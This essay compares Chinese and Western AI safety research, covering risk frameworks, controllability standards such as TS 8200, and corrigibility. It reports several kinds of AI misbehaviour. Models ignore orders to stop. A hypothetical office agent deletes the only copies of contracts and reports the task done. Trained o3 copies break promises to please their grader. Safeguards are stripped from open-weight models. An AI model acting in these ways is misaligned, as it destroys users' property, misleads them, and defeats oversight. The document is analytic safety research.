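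Ji and colleagues can accept most of this, but their practical concern remains. The behaviour a model learns in pre-training and later returns to isn't particularly safe, and anyone can train a model whose weights are public. They warn that better ways of reversing alignment would make it much cheaper to strip the safeguards from open models. Cleaning the pre-training data would help, but they consider it expensive. Huang and colleagues suggest the cheaper measure of training on more varied safety examples, which made models safer and slowed the loss of that safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that some training examples cause much more reversion than others, so developers may be able to leave out the worst ones. It is unclear how well any of this applies to the largest models, since neither team tested a model with more than 13 billion parameters.

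### The AI-45° Law

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which Zhou Bowen wrote with three co-authors at Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes that safety and capability should improve at the same rate throughout AI development. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, such progress follows a 45-degree line. Yang and colleagues allow some departure from the line but think that AI has fallen far below it, and they call the result "crippled AI".

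The graph also has a red line and a yellow line. Systems beyond the red line, towards the lower right, are capable enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe and not safe enough to prevent it. Yang and colleagues take their examples from the Beijing statement of March 2024. The yellow line is an earlier warning. Models that have not reached it need only basic tests, while those past it need stricter safeguards.

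Developers would add three layers of methods to stay near the 45-degree line. Yang and colleagues base the layers on computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between noticing that things go together, predicting what an action will cause, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. In the "approximate alignment" layer, a model learns human values from examples of good answers. In the "intervenable" layer, people can follow a model's reasoning, step in and correct it. This layer includes learning from human feedback, so it would cover Safe RLHF. In the "reflectable" layer, a system examines its own decisions and considers what a different choice would have led to.

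The layers support trustworthiness at five levels, which are perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. At the end of 2024, Yang and colleagues placed most language models at the perception level and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, at the reasoning level. The higher levels depend more on reflection, because people can't check every step of a system that works alone. But reflection could also help a system mislead its testers, the danger that Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen's team warned of in 2021.

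The 45-degree line has a more basic problem, because an angle on a graph depends on the units, and Yang and colleagues give none for either axis. Suppose a model's safety score rises from 90 to 95 out of 100 while its capability score rises from 60 to 70. In points, safety has improved half as much as capability, so it is falling behind. But safety failures have halved, from 10 to 5, while capability failures have fallen by only a quarter, from 40 to 30. Safety is well ahead by that measure, and neither measure is obviously the right one.

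Even if safety and capability could be measured on a common scale, there would be no particular reason for them to improve at the same rate. Failures are more acceptable in a program that recommends films than in one that runs a power grid, so safety may have to improve faster than capability as systems take on more dangerous work.

Yang and colleagues describe the law as a guiding principle, which is the best way to defend it. *R²AI* (2025) gives a looser version, in which short departures from the line are tolerable, long periods below it increase the risk of catastrophe, and going above it may hold back innovation unnecessarily. As a guiding principle, the law is a sensible reminder to developers not to let safety work fall behind. A regulator cannot use it to check whether a particular model complies, but can use a red line, which requires only a threshold for one dangerous ability rather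 than a common scale for everything.

### SafeWork-R1

*R²AI* also describes safety as an ability that should develop along with intelligence, and rejects the idea that it is a constraint, which is how Safe RLHF treats it. Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model this way, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that handles both text and images.

The laboratory first trained the model on examples of long chains of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded safety, good values, knowledge and general ability together. Next it trained the model to reason more briefly, on the theory that efficient reasoning is also safer, and finally to search outside sources and check them against its existing knowledge.

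Separate models, called verifiers, graded the answers. The laboratory trained its safety verifier on 45,000 examples, most of which combined text and images, and on 20,000 harmless requests. Labellers had a category for unnecessary refusals. These precautions address the excessive refusals that affected RealSafe-R1.

SafeWork-R1 scored on average 46.54 per cent higher than the original model on safety tests and 13.45 per cent higher on seven tests of general ability. It scored 92.0 per cent on MM-SafetyBench, which pairs dangerous requests with images, and 65.3 per cent on FLAMES, a Chinese test of values. It also outscored GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, two leading models of the time, on the safety tests. In one example, a user sent a picture of someone snowboarding in a city and asked how to improve their balance. The model gave advice, then warned that urban snowboarding is risky and suggested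 checking whether the place was safe and open to the public.

These results, like those of STAIR, show that developers can improve safety without giving up ability. They are weaker evidence for the AI-45° Law. Plotted directly, the two average gains give a line at about 74 degrees, far steeper than the law's 45. The laboratory regards this as a move towards the 45-degree line because it believes the original model was below it, but without a common scale for safety and ability, nobody can check where the model started.

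The verifiers are the method's weakest point. On the laboratory's own test set, the safety verifier was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-4.1. A model trained to satisfy the verifier may learn to exploit its mistakes, a form of reward hacking. The laboratory did use several verifiers, some based on fixed rules, and also tested the model on public benchmarks. But it chose the verifier's risk categories to match the benchmarks, so high scores may not carry over to dangers that the benchmarks leave out.

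### Red and yellow lines in practice

In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which turns the red and yellow lines into a procedure. An evaluator considers where a model will operate, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would enable it. For example, a model that can provide information about viruses is more dangerous if anyone can download it and a terrorist group wants to use it.

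Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the procedure to seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion among AI systems. A model in the green zone needs only routine monitoring. If it is in the yellow zone, developers should strengthen its safeguards and restrict its use. If it is in the red zone, they should suspend development, deployment or both.

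In the July 2025 evaluations, no recent leading model crossed a red line in any area, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The London statement on AI's hacking abilities made the cyberattack finding less reassuring only nine months later. Either models had improved very quickly or the tests had missed some of their abilities, and both possibilities are reasons not to rely on a single evaluation. The framework addresses this by placing the yellow line well before the red one and continuing to monitor models, which works if the tests are repeated faster than the models improve.

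Concordia began regular monitoring of this kind in 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises its first report, which covered models from 15 leading developers worldwide. On a scale where higher scores mean stronger safeguards, 40 per cent of the models scored above 80 and 20 per cent below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families scored above 80 on every test. On MASK, a test of honesty, just four models scored above 80, and 30 per cent scored below 50.

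In May 2026 Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is probably because misuse is easier to train against. Developers know what a harmful answer looks like, and methods such as Safe RLHF and STAIR penalise it directly. It is harder to write examples that train a model not to conceal its aims or ignore an order to stop. Zeng's group had found the same gap in Gemini 3 Pro, which resisted most jailbreaks but did not stop on command.

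The split is also a problem for the AI-45° Law, which puts all of safety on one axis. If a model's score for resisting misuse rose from 60 to 90 while its score for staying under control remained at 60, its average would rise to 75. The model would appear safer on the graph, although the danger that most worries Yao and Hinton had not changed.

In August 2026 the newsletter reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so changes in measurement may account for part of the rise.

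These tests arguably measure loss of control only indirectly. A model might lie in an honesty test but never try to escape its operators, or do well in the test while planning to escape. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or mislead people about its actions and intentions. The model's results on other tests would then be less reliable too, including those that put it in the green zone.

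## What controllability means, and how far Chinese and Western framings differ

Concordia uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a model. The Chinese word *kekong* ("controllable") is broader. Officials and researchers use it, or words close to it, to mean that a machine behaves predictably, that a person can stop it, that society can regulate it, that the state decides what it may publish, or that the country can build it without depending on foreigners. A system can be controllable in one of these senses but not the others, so whether Chinese and Western researchers want the same thing depends on which sense they mean.

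### Five kinds of control

In March 2024, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, set out "three ensures" for AI. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, one was safety, which included keeping people in control, making systems easier to interpret and predict, and assessing their risks. A lift is controllable in the sense that it predictably goes to the floor someone selects, without supervision. But a predictable system can still disobey. In the tests by Zeng Yi's group, two models ignored the order to stop every time.

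The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 helped to publish in September 2025, emphasizes the power to intervene. It calls for people to keep the final authority over decisions. For extreme situations, it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control", as Sheehan and Singer report. This sense of controllability is the closest to the English "loss of control" and to the international standards definition, which concerns an outsider's ability to intervene in a system.

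Legal scholars often use "controllability" to mean control by society. A group centred on the China University of Political Science and Law wrote in early 2026 that as AI becomes more capable, its risks shift from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme", according to AI Safety in China. "Controllable" here describes the risk rather than the AI. A faulty model in one hospital is a controllable risk even if the hospital can't correct it, because a regulator can order the hospital to stop using it. A regulator can't do this with a model that anyone can download. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University therefore want a permanent centre to assess open models before they spread.

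Content control usually falls under *anquan*. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI focus on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive output. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of accounts from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, that people close to China's regulators defined "safety" in practice as security and information control.

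National independence has its own phrase, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控, "independent and controllable"). Xi used it at the April 2025 Politburo session where Zheng Nanning lectured, to call for an independent and controllable system of AI hardware and basic software. He had already raised the concern after the United States banned supplies to ZTE in 2018, when he told scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies. China is still some way from that independence. Graylin and colleagues heard that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that Chinese companies still trained their leading models largely on American chips, which they used through partners abroad.

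These kinds of control can conflict. Suppose an American chip came with a switch that let its manufacturer shut it down remotely. A safety engineer might welcome the switch as a last resort, but a Chinese official would see it as the dependence that *zizhu kekong* is meant to end. Pursuing independence can also come at the expense of safety testing. Several people at the conference argued that labs short of computing power use less of it for safety tests. They had an interest in saying so because they want access to more chips, but a company with too few chips probably will use most of them for training.

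### An office agent deletes some contracts

In early 2026 many people in China installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw might misread what its user wanted, or follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". AI Safety in China reported that the manual's title got more than a million views on one social network.

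In a hypothetical example, an office employee tells an agent of this kind to save the month's accounts to a shared drive within half an hour. The drive is full, so the agent deletes a folder called "old", which holds the only copies of some signed contracts. It then saves the accounts and reports that the task is done.

None of the Chinese researchers in this debate has discussed this case, but their published views suggest what each would say.

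| Approach | What went wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Bo's third-generation AI | The agent learned patterns of office work without understanding what a contract is | Explicit knowledge about files and the consequences of losing them |
| Robustness and interpretability research | The agent failed in an unusual situation, and nobody could see why | Tests with full drives and misleading folder names, and tools that explain the choice |
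| He Jifeng's formal methods | Nobody had specified when the agent may delete a file | A proven program that blocks deletion unless a second copy exists |
| Wu Jiangxing's endogenous security | A single component could do irreversible damage | Several differently built agents that vote on each deletion |
| Zheng Nanning's hybrid intelligence | The machine took a decision that needed a person's judgement | The employee's approval |
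| Song-Chun Zhu's value learning | The agent misjudged how much the employee valued the contracts | A conversation in which the agent explains its plan and learns from the reply |
| Zeng Yi's moral AI | The agent did not care whom the loss would hurt | Empathy, together with red lines |
| Safe RLHF, from Peking University | Training rewarded finished tasks and put too little cost on destruction | A separate cost for harmful actions, with a limit on it |
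| Academicians who fear loss of control | The agent removed an obstacle without permission, as a stronger system might remove a supervisor | Red lines, tests before release and limits on autonomy |

Most of these answers could be right, because the deletion alone does not reveal its cause, though the agent's log might. If the agent mistook the contracts for duplicates, the cause was a lack of knowledge that better values would not have fixed. If a web page contained a hidden instruction to delete the folder, the office had an ordinary security problem. But the log might instead show that the agent knew nobody had another copy, expected the employee to object, and deleted the folder anyway because the deadline was near. CNCERT's warnings about misread intentions and hidden instructions don't cover this last case, because the agent understood the employee and chose to delete the folder itself.

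Some precautions work whatever the cause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents ten principles for managing agents, which draw on practice at leading companies and rules in China, the United States, Singapore and the European Union. One, "least privilege", is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that can add files but not delete them will not lose the contracts, whether it is ignorant, hijacked or reckless. Two other principles, interruptibility and human oversight, would help less here, because the deletion takes a second and the employee may be away. Keeping deleted files for 30 days would help more. Least privilege would protect less if the employee had asked the agent to clear space on the drive, because the agent would then have needed permission to delete files.

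Controlling a model's written output is not enough to control its actions. In early 2026, CAICT tested agents that run on users' own devices and found that they seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. A Chinese standards body has since published a 90-page report that describes 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

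### A defective method or a learned goal

Zhang Bo traces unsafe AI to a method of learning that produces patterns without understanding, so his account doesn't easily explain an agent that knowingly deletes the contracts. Many Western alignment researchers worry more about the goals a system acquires in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tests for one such goal. That goal is to please the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers.

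It is difficult to detect whether a model is optimising for its grader's approval, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. To separate the two, the team took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. It trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. One version's documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finished tasks. Putting this information in a prompt would have been less reliable, since the model might have treated it as false or detected that it was being tested.

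Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task. The early copy broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late copy broke it 87 and 9 per cent of the time, respectively, so further training had widened the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points. The 87 per cent was close to the late copy's rate before it learned anything from the documents.

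Højmark and colleagues tested whether training had just made the model more suggestible, using matters of no moral importance, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later copies increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader, later copies behaved much like earlier ones.

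Zhang could reasonably cite these results in support of his view. The paper opens with older examples of models that were right for the wrong reasons, including a program meant to detect pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. The bird unit in VGG-16 has the same kind of fault.

But the two diagnoses lead to different remedies. X-rays from more hospitals, or some explicit knowledge of lungs, should improve the pneumonia program, but more data or knowledge would not improve a model that already understands what its developers want. The late copy of o3, for example, often wrote out the conflict in its reasoning before it broke the promise. More varied training may not help either, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward will score as well as an honest one. A third-generation system trained with rewards could have the same fault, and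 its better understanding might make it better at guessing.

The copies lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives a model before release, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can acquire an unwanted goal as a side effect of learning to be useful. It also closely fits the file case, where an agent that has learned to please a grader of finished tasks will save the accounts by six.

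Chinese researchers do not reject this diagnosis. The Peking University alignment survey also cites reward hacking as a cause, and AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents in October 2026. The disagreement seems to depend more on what researchers have worked on than on their nationality. Zhang formed his view while working on image classifiers, which have no tasks to finish, while people who train agents with rewards see models cheat.

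### A constraint or a disposition

Suppose the employee sees the agent about to delete the folder and orders it to stop. The agent may stop because of an outside constraint, such as a switch that cuts its access, or because it is corrigible, meaning ready to accept correction. He Jifeng's proofs and Wu Jiangxing's voting components are outside constraints. Zeng Yi wants AI to have inner values as well as supervision.

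The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a machine has a reason to accept correction as long as it is unsure what people want. Say that the agent cares about the employee's time and thinks the employee would approve of the deletion with probability p. Replacing the contracts would take L minutes, and answering a question takes c minutes. The agent should ask before it deletes the folder if

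$$(1 - p)\,L > c$$

If L is 1,000 minutes and c is 2, an agent that is 95 per cent sure expects to waste 50 minutes by going ahead, so it asks, but one that is 99.9 per cent sure expects to waste only one minute, so it doesn't ask. The agent defers only when it is unsure enough, and a confident agent may be wrong. The argument also fails completely for an agent that cares about its grader and not about the employee.

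Western companies have therefore begun to require deference directly. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Under a new principle, models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). Microsoft had published a 37-page draft code a month earlier. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) described it as an attempt to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026), the draft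 ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under that rule the agent should leave the folder alone, miss the deadline and tell the employee that the drive is full.

A code describes the behaviour a company wants, but training may not produce that behaviour. When Microsoft published its draft, the company had not yet used it in training. A model like the late copy of o3 might also accept a shutdown only while it believed that the grader rewarded doing so.

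Outside constraints can work even if a model is insincere, but only if it cannot get round them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control until nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Casper and Mindermann treat such behaviour as a present problem, because some models can tell when they are being tested. They add that developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, which makes the outside constraint itself a model whose reliability depends on its own disposition. So neither outside constraints nor training can replace the other. Engineers in both China and the West already combine them, though He and Wu put most of their trust in structure and OpenAI puts much of its trust in training.

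### Whose values and whose control

OpenAI is fairly open about who controls its models. It writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains. The Spec is founded on faithfulness to human intent, but when instructions conflict, an updated "chain of command" determines whose take priority.

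China has a chain of command too, with the state at the top. Sheehan and Singer describe the Party as worried that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". A Party official may see little difference between human control and Party control, since the Party claims to act for the people, but someone who takes "human control" to mean control by users or voters will see a very large one.

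In the file case, if a manager orders the agent to delete the contracts because fraud investigators have asked for them, Chinese and Western developers would presumably both want it to refuse, even though its user intends the deletion. The difference matters if the folder contains an essay that Chinese content rules forbid and the employee asks the agent to post it online. An agent that refuses is under control by a Chinese regulator's standard but has failed the user by OpenAI's, unless the essay crosses one of the company's own boundaries.

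The Western arrangement also has a legitimacy problem, because few users have any say in the boundaries a company sets, and the company can change them at any time. Users can at least move to a competitor with different rules, whereas every public chatbot in China has to follow the state's rules. Zeng Yi's "co-alignment" fits neither arrangement, because very capable machines would eventually help write the values.

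### Present harms or extreme risks

The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2024 that, for most of the previous five years, outsiders could not tell whether Chinese scientists and officials shared Western worries about catastrophic AI. Some now clearly do, but they disagree about how urgent the problem is. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT acknowledged in a report that general AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

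Likelihood alone is a poor guide to priority. If an ordinary failure is certain to happen and a disaster a thousand times worse has a 1 per cent chance, the disaster accounts for ten times as much expected harm. CAICT could reply that nobody knows the disaster's real probability, and that regulators learn more from failures they can observe. That is a good reason to focus inspections on ordinary failures, but research on disasters has to start years before anyone needs the results.

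CAICT has since expanded its own safety benchmark, adding deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse in February 2026. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

Visitors to the World AI Conference that July came back with different impressions. Graylin found that loss of control was largely absent from the priorities of Chinese companies, which treated safety as a matter of complying with rules, and he expected regulators to give little support to proposals about loss of control. Triolo, writing in the same collection, called Xi's remarks on AI safety groundbreaking and quoted a leading safety researcher's joke that they "could have been written by me". Both can be right, since Graylin was describing companies and regulators, while Triolo was describing a speech. The companies matter more for now because they train the models, but they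 respond to regulation, and in September 2026 AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

Graylin also noticed that Chinese laboratories define general AI as "smart enough to do human work", not as something conscious or godlike, and thought that this might cause misunderstandings with Americans. The Singapore Consensus, which scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped to write, defines it similarly in its glossary, as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. Western researchers also think about present harms, and the 2026 edition gives a great deal of space to cyberattacks, sexual abuse images and chatbots' part in suicides.

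### How much of the contrast is real

Comparing Chinese "trustworthy AI" with Western "alignment" means comparing two fields as much as two regions, so the differences don't necessarily show that the two traditions see the problem differently. Western researchers have also worked on trustworthy AI. Researchers at Google and several universities described adversarial examples in 2013, years before the Tsinghua group altered its picture of the Alps. DARPA ran a large programme on explainable AI. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, published a case for combining neural networks with explicit knowledge in 2020, the same year as Zhang Bo's paper. The European Union's expert group issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019, with seven requirements, starting with human agency and oversight, then technical robustness and safety. A European engineer would object to little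 in most Chinese writing about *kexin* systems.

The comparison also leaves out Chinese alignment research, which Concordia AI has tried to count. For *The State of AI Safety in China*, it collected papers from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It found about 130, averaging 6 a month in the first seven months and nearly 15 a month in the next six. Alignment was the largest topic, far ahead of interpretability. Concordia identified 11 leading research groups, mostly at universities and mostly in Beijing and Shanghai.

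These numbers show that a substantial Chinese field existed by 2024, but they are a poor measure of how Chinese researchers in general think about safety. Concordia counted only work on frontier AI, which mostly meant large models, and left out model security and military uses. These criteria exclude Wu Jiangxing's voting hardware, He Jifeng's proofs and nearly all the Tsinghua work on image classifiers. They select the Chinese research that most resembles Western AI safety, so the results can be expected to resemble it too.

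The categories also affect the totals. Concordia adapted them from the American researcher Dan Hendrycks, and its alignment category covers anything that controls a model's tendencies or makes its actions beneficial, including work on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Under the Peking University survey's definition, papers on robustness and interpretability would also count as alignment, so the topic would look even larger. The growth from 6 to 15 papers a month came during a boom in large-model research, so safety's share of that research may not have grown. The count also ended before reasoning models such as R1 and agents such as OpenClaw changed what researchers could study.

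Joint documents are better evidence of agreement because people from both sides have to accept the same words. Scientists first met in Singapore in April 2025 and agreed on three areas of research: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition of the resulting document adds society's resilience to failures and misuse. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of CAICT, Alibaba, Huawei, Ant Group and the leading American companies. Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen sat on the steering committee with Bengio and Russell.

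In their glossary, Casper and Mindermann define control as monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary so that it behaves as desired. They define alignment in the usual way, as making AI act as intended. These definitions fit the power to intervene and, more loosely, predictable behaviour, but they don't specify whose wishes or intentions the system should follow. The document excluded research on AI policy, and the contributors spoke only for themselves, which probably made agreement easier. A Huawei engineer and an OpenAI scientist can share a method for stopping an agent without discussing who may order it to stop, what it may publish or whose chips it runs on.

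The two governments have also come close to agreeing on wording. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to Voice of America (November 2026) in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*. A rule about military decisions would at least identify which people must be involved. "Always under human control" could mean control by a user, a company, a regulator or a ruling party, so both governments can accept it without changing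 who controls their AI systems.

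## Standards for trustworthiness, robustness and controllability

To test whether an AI system is controllable, engineers need a definition of "control" that some systems would not meet. Chinese standards bodies have been writing such definitions since about 2018. Most of the resulting standards are voluntary. Codes beginning with GB/T mark recommended national standards, and those beginning with T/ mark association standards, which sometimes serve as trial versions of national ones.

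### CAICT's five properties

CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a research arm of the online retailer JD.com, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in July 2021. Although the paper credits He Jifeng with bringing the term to China, its idea of trust relies little on proof. In the preface, they appeal to the AI principles that the G20 countries adopted in 2019 and to Xi Jinping's 2018 call for secure, reliable and controllable AI. They name stability, explainability and fairness as the core concerns. They also recommend more legislation, commercial insurance for AI and a cautious approach to research on general AI. MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021) described the paper as similar to work elsewhere, most of which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend.

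Two years later Wang Yuntao of CAICT complained that "empty talk" about trustworthy AI was not enough, and that it was hard to get programmers to solve ethical problems. In *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, Wang (2023) matched CAICT's five properties with engineering tasks at each stage of a product's life. The table gives one design measure for each property, along with the tests.

| Property | Measure at the design stage | Tests during development |
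|---|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | A way for a person to take over | Security and robustness |
| Transparent and explainable | A method that people can explain in theory | Reproducibility |
| Data protection | An assessment of the risks to data | A review of how the company collects, uses and stores data |
| Clear responsibility | Defined rights and duties for users | Traceability |
| Diversity and inclusion | Fair design | Fairness |

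The tests are narrower than the properties they are meant to assess. A reproducible system gives the same result each time, which is useful to an investigator but doesn't explain why it gave that result. Inception v3, for example, would label the doctored photograph of the Alps a dog every time. The gap is even wider for controllability, because designers have to provide a way for a person to take over, but none of the tests specifically checks whether the takeover works.

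Wang's example of "loss of control" is also very different from Andrew Yao's. Wang cites a press report that attributes more than 90 per cent of Tesla accidents to "loss of control", meaning that drivers could not control their cars.

### From altered photographs to a pass mark

Robustness was easier to turn into a test because the Tsinghua experiments on altered images were already tests. Wang cites a report that RealAI, which shares researchers with Tsinghua, had unlocked 19 phones with "confrontation" glasses. The word is a literal translation of the Chinese for "adversarial", and the glasses carry a pattern that makes a face-recognition program mistake the wearer for the phone's owner.

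A national standard on the security of machine-learning algorithms, GB/T 42888, took effect in March 2024, according to Code of China's *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023). In November 2025, Sichuan province's cybersecurity association published a more specialised standard, T/CSAS 0030. The association explains in a drafting note that the new standard had to be consistent with GB/T 42888 and with national standards on AI terminology and deep learning (四川省网络空间安全协会, 2025). One of the standard's eight chapters covers testing with adversarial attacks, and others set requirements for algorithms that classify things and for those that generate content.

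A research institute of CETC, a state-owned defence electronics group, led the drafting. The other drafters were two companies and a joint laboratory. No university was among the drafters, but Tsinghua's ideas could have reached them through published papers and earlier standards.

To turn robustness into a test of this kind, the drafters have to choose a set of n photographs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, a list A of attacks, and a pass mark τ. A strict version would require

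$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{a \in A}\, \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big] \;\ge\; \tau$$

The bracket equals 1 if the classifier f labels the attacked photograph correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Because of the minimum, a photograph counts only if the classifier gets it right under every attack on the list. Suppose there are three attacks, and each fools the classifier on a different tenth of the photographs. The strict score is 70 per cent, but the average over the three attacks is 90 per cent. If the pass mark is 80 per cent, the classifier fails on the strict score but passes on the average.

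The choice of attacks matters even more. The Tsinghua denoiser scored well against attackers who did not know it was there, so it would do well in any test that used only such attacks. The pixel limits in the Tsinghua experiments would also exclude RealAI's glasses, which greatly change a small part of the picture. A phone could therefore pass a test with those limits and still unlock for a stranger wearing such glasses.

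CAICT's definition also leaves out accidents. Wang, quoting the computer scientist Tao Dacheng, defines stability as the ability to resist malicious attacks. Researchers usually also include the ability to handle unusual inputs, such as a road sign half covered in snow. The omission is odd because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both accidents and attacks.

A pass mark also doesn't reflect Zhang Bo's explanation of the problem, because a classifier that understands what it sees and one that engineers have patched against the listed attacks can both pass. That may not matter much to a company buying a face-recognition system, because it needs to compare products, and a published test, even a narrow one, is more useful for that than a theory of learning.

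### Controllability in ISO/IEC TS 8200

The most exact definition of controllability is in TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification (TS) from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. A technical specification has a lower status than a full international standard.

Clause 3 defines a controller as "an authorized human or another external agent" and a control point as a part of the system where the controller can act, such as a switch. A state is safe if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states are unsafe, and so is any state whose safety is uncertain.

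The main idea, set out in Clause 5, is that a system is controllable if a controller can intervene in how it works. To allow this, the system must be able to show the controller its current state and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

The office agent that deleted the contracts would therefore have to show that it was about to delete a folder, and stop if the employee told it to. Clause 5 also recommends that each state last long enough for people to test it or act on it, so the agent might announce the deletion a minute before carrying it out.

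Clause 6 covers control itself, including the resources it requires and how one controller hands over to another. If a self-driving car travelling at 30 metres per second signals its passenger to take the wheel, and the passenger needs ten seconds to put down a book and understand the road, the car covers 300 metres in the meantime. Its designers have to decide who is driving during those ten seconds. ISO/IEC say that such transfers should stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and warn that there may be uncertainty on both sides during the handover.

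The remaining clauses turn this into requirements and tests. Clause 7 sets out the requirements, including separate ones for systems that keep learning, and gives a scale of controllability levels. Clause 8 applies the requirements to each stage of design and development. Clause 9 covers functional tests, which in software engineering check whether something works, and non-functional tests, which check qualities such as speed. Two annexes give examples of the reports testers should produce.

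ISO/IEC treat a controllable AI system as two connected systems, one that does the work and one that controls it. They note that this arrangement can be important when nobody can fully explain or verify the system that does the work.

Checking controllability against a list of states suits machines whose states designers can list in advance. A lift may be moving, stopped or broken, and a technician can check each state. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and designers would not think to list a state called "planning to mislead the tester". They could still use a short list, such as "running", "paused" and "stopped". The two models that ignored every order to stop in tests by Zeng Yi's group would fail a check based on that list, but a model that obeyed during the test and disobeyed afterwards would pass.

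ISO/IEC define an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions. Their examples of causes are interrupted communication, "system defection" (probably meaning a defect), limited resources and security. The list is open-ended, but the definition fits a robot with a broken radio better than a model that receives instructions correctly but has learned not to follow them.

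In TS 8200, ISO/IEC deliberately define controllability without requiring a human controller. The controller may be another machine, so a factory in which one AI supervises another could satisfy the definition with no people present. ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite for human oversight.

### Who wrote it

China seems to have led the work on TS 8200. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reported on a December 2023 meeting of SC42, the Chinese AI standards committee. Its report, *The Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists TS 8200 among four unfinished international documents on which China was playing the leading role. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Basic Standards Working Group* describes a Chinese group that also has TS 8200 on its work list. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which runs the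 Chinese committee's secretariat, leads that group. One deputy is Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, and the other comes from the telecommunications company ZTE.

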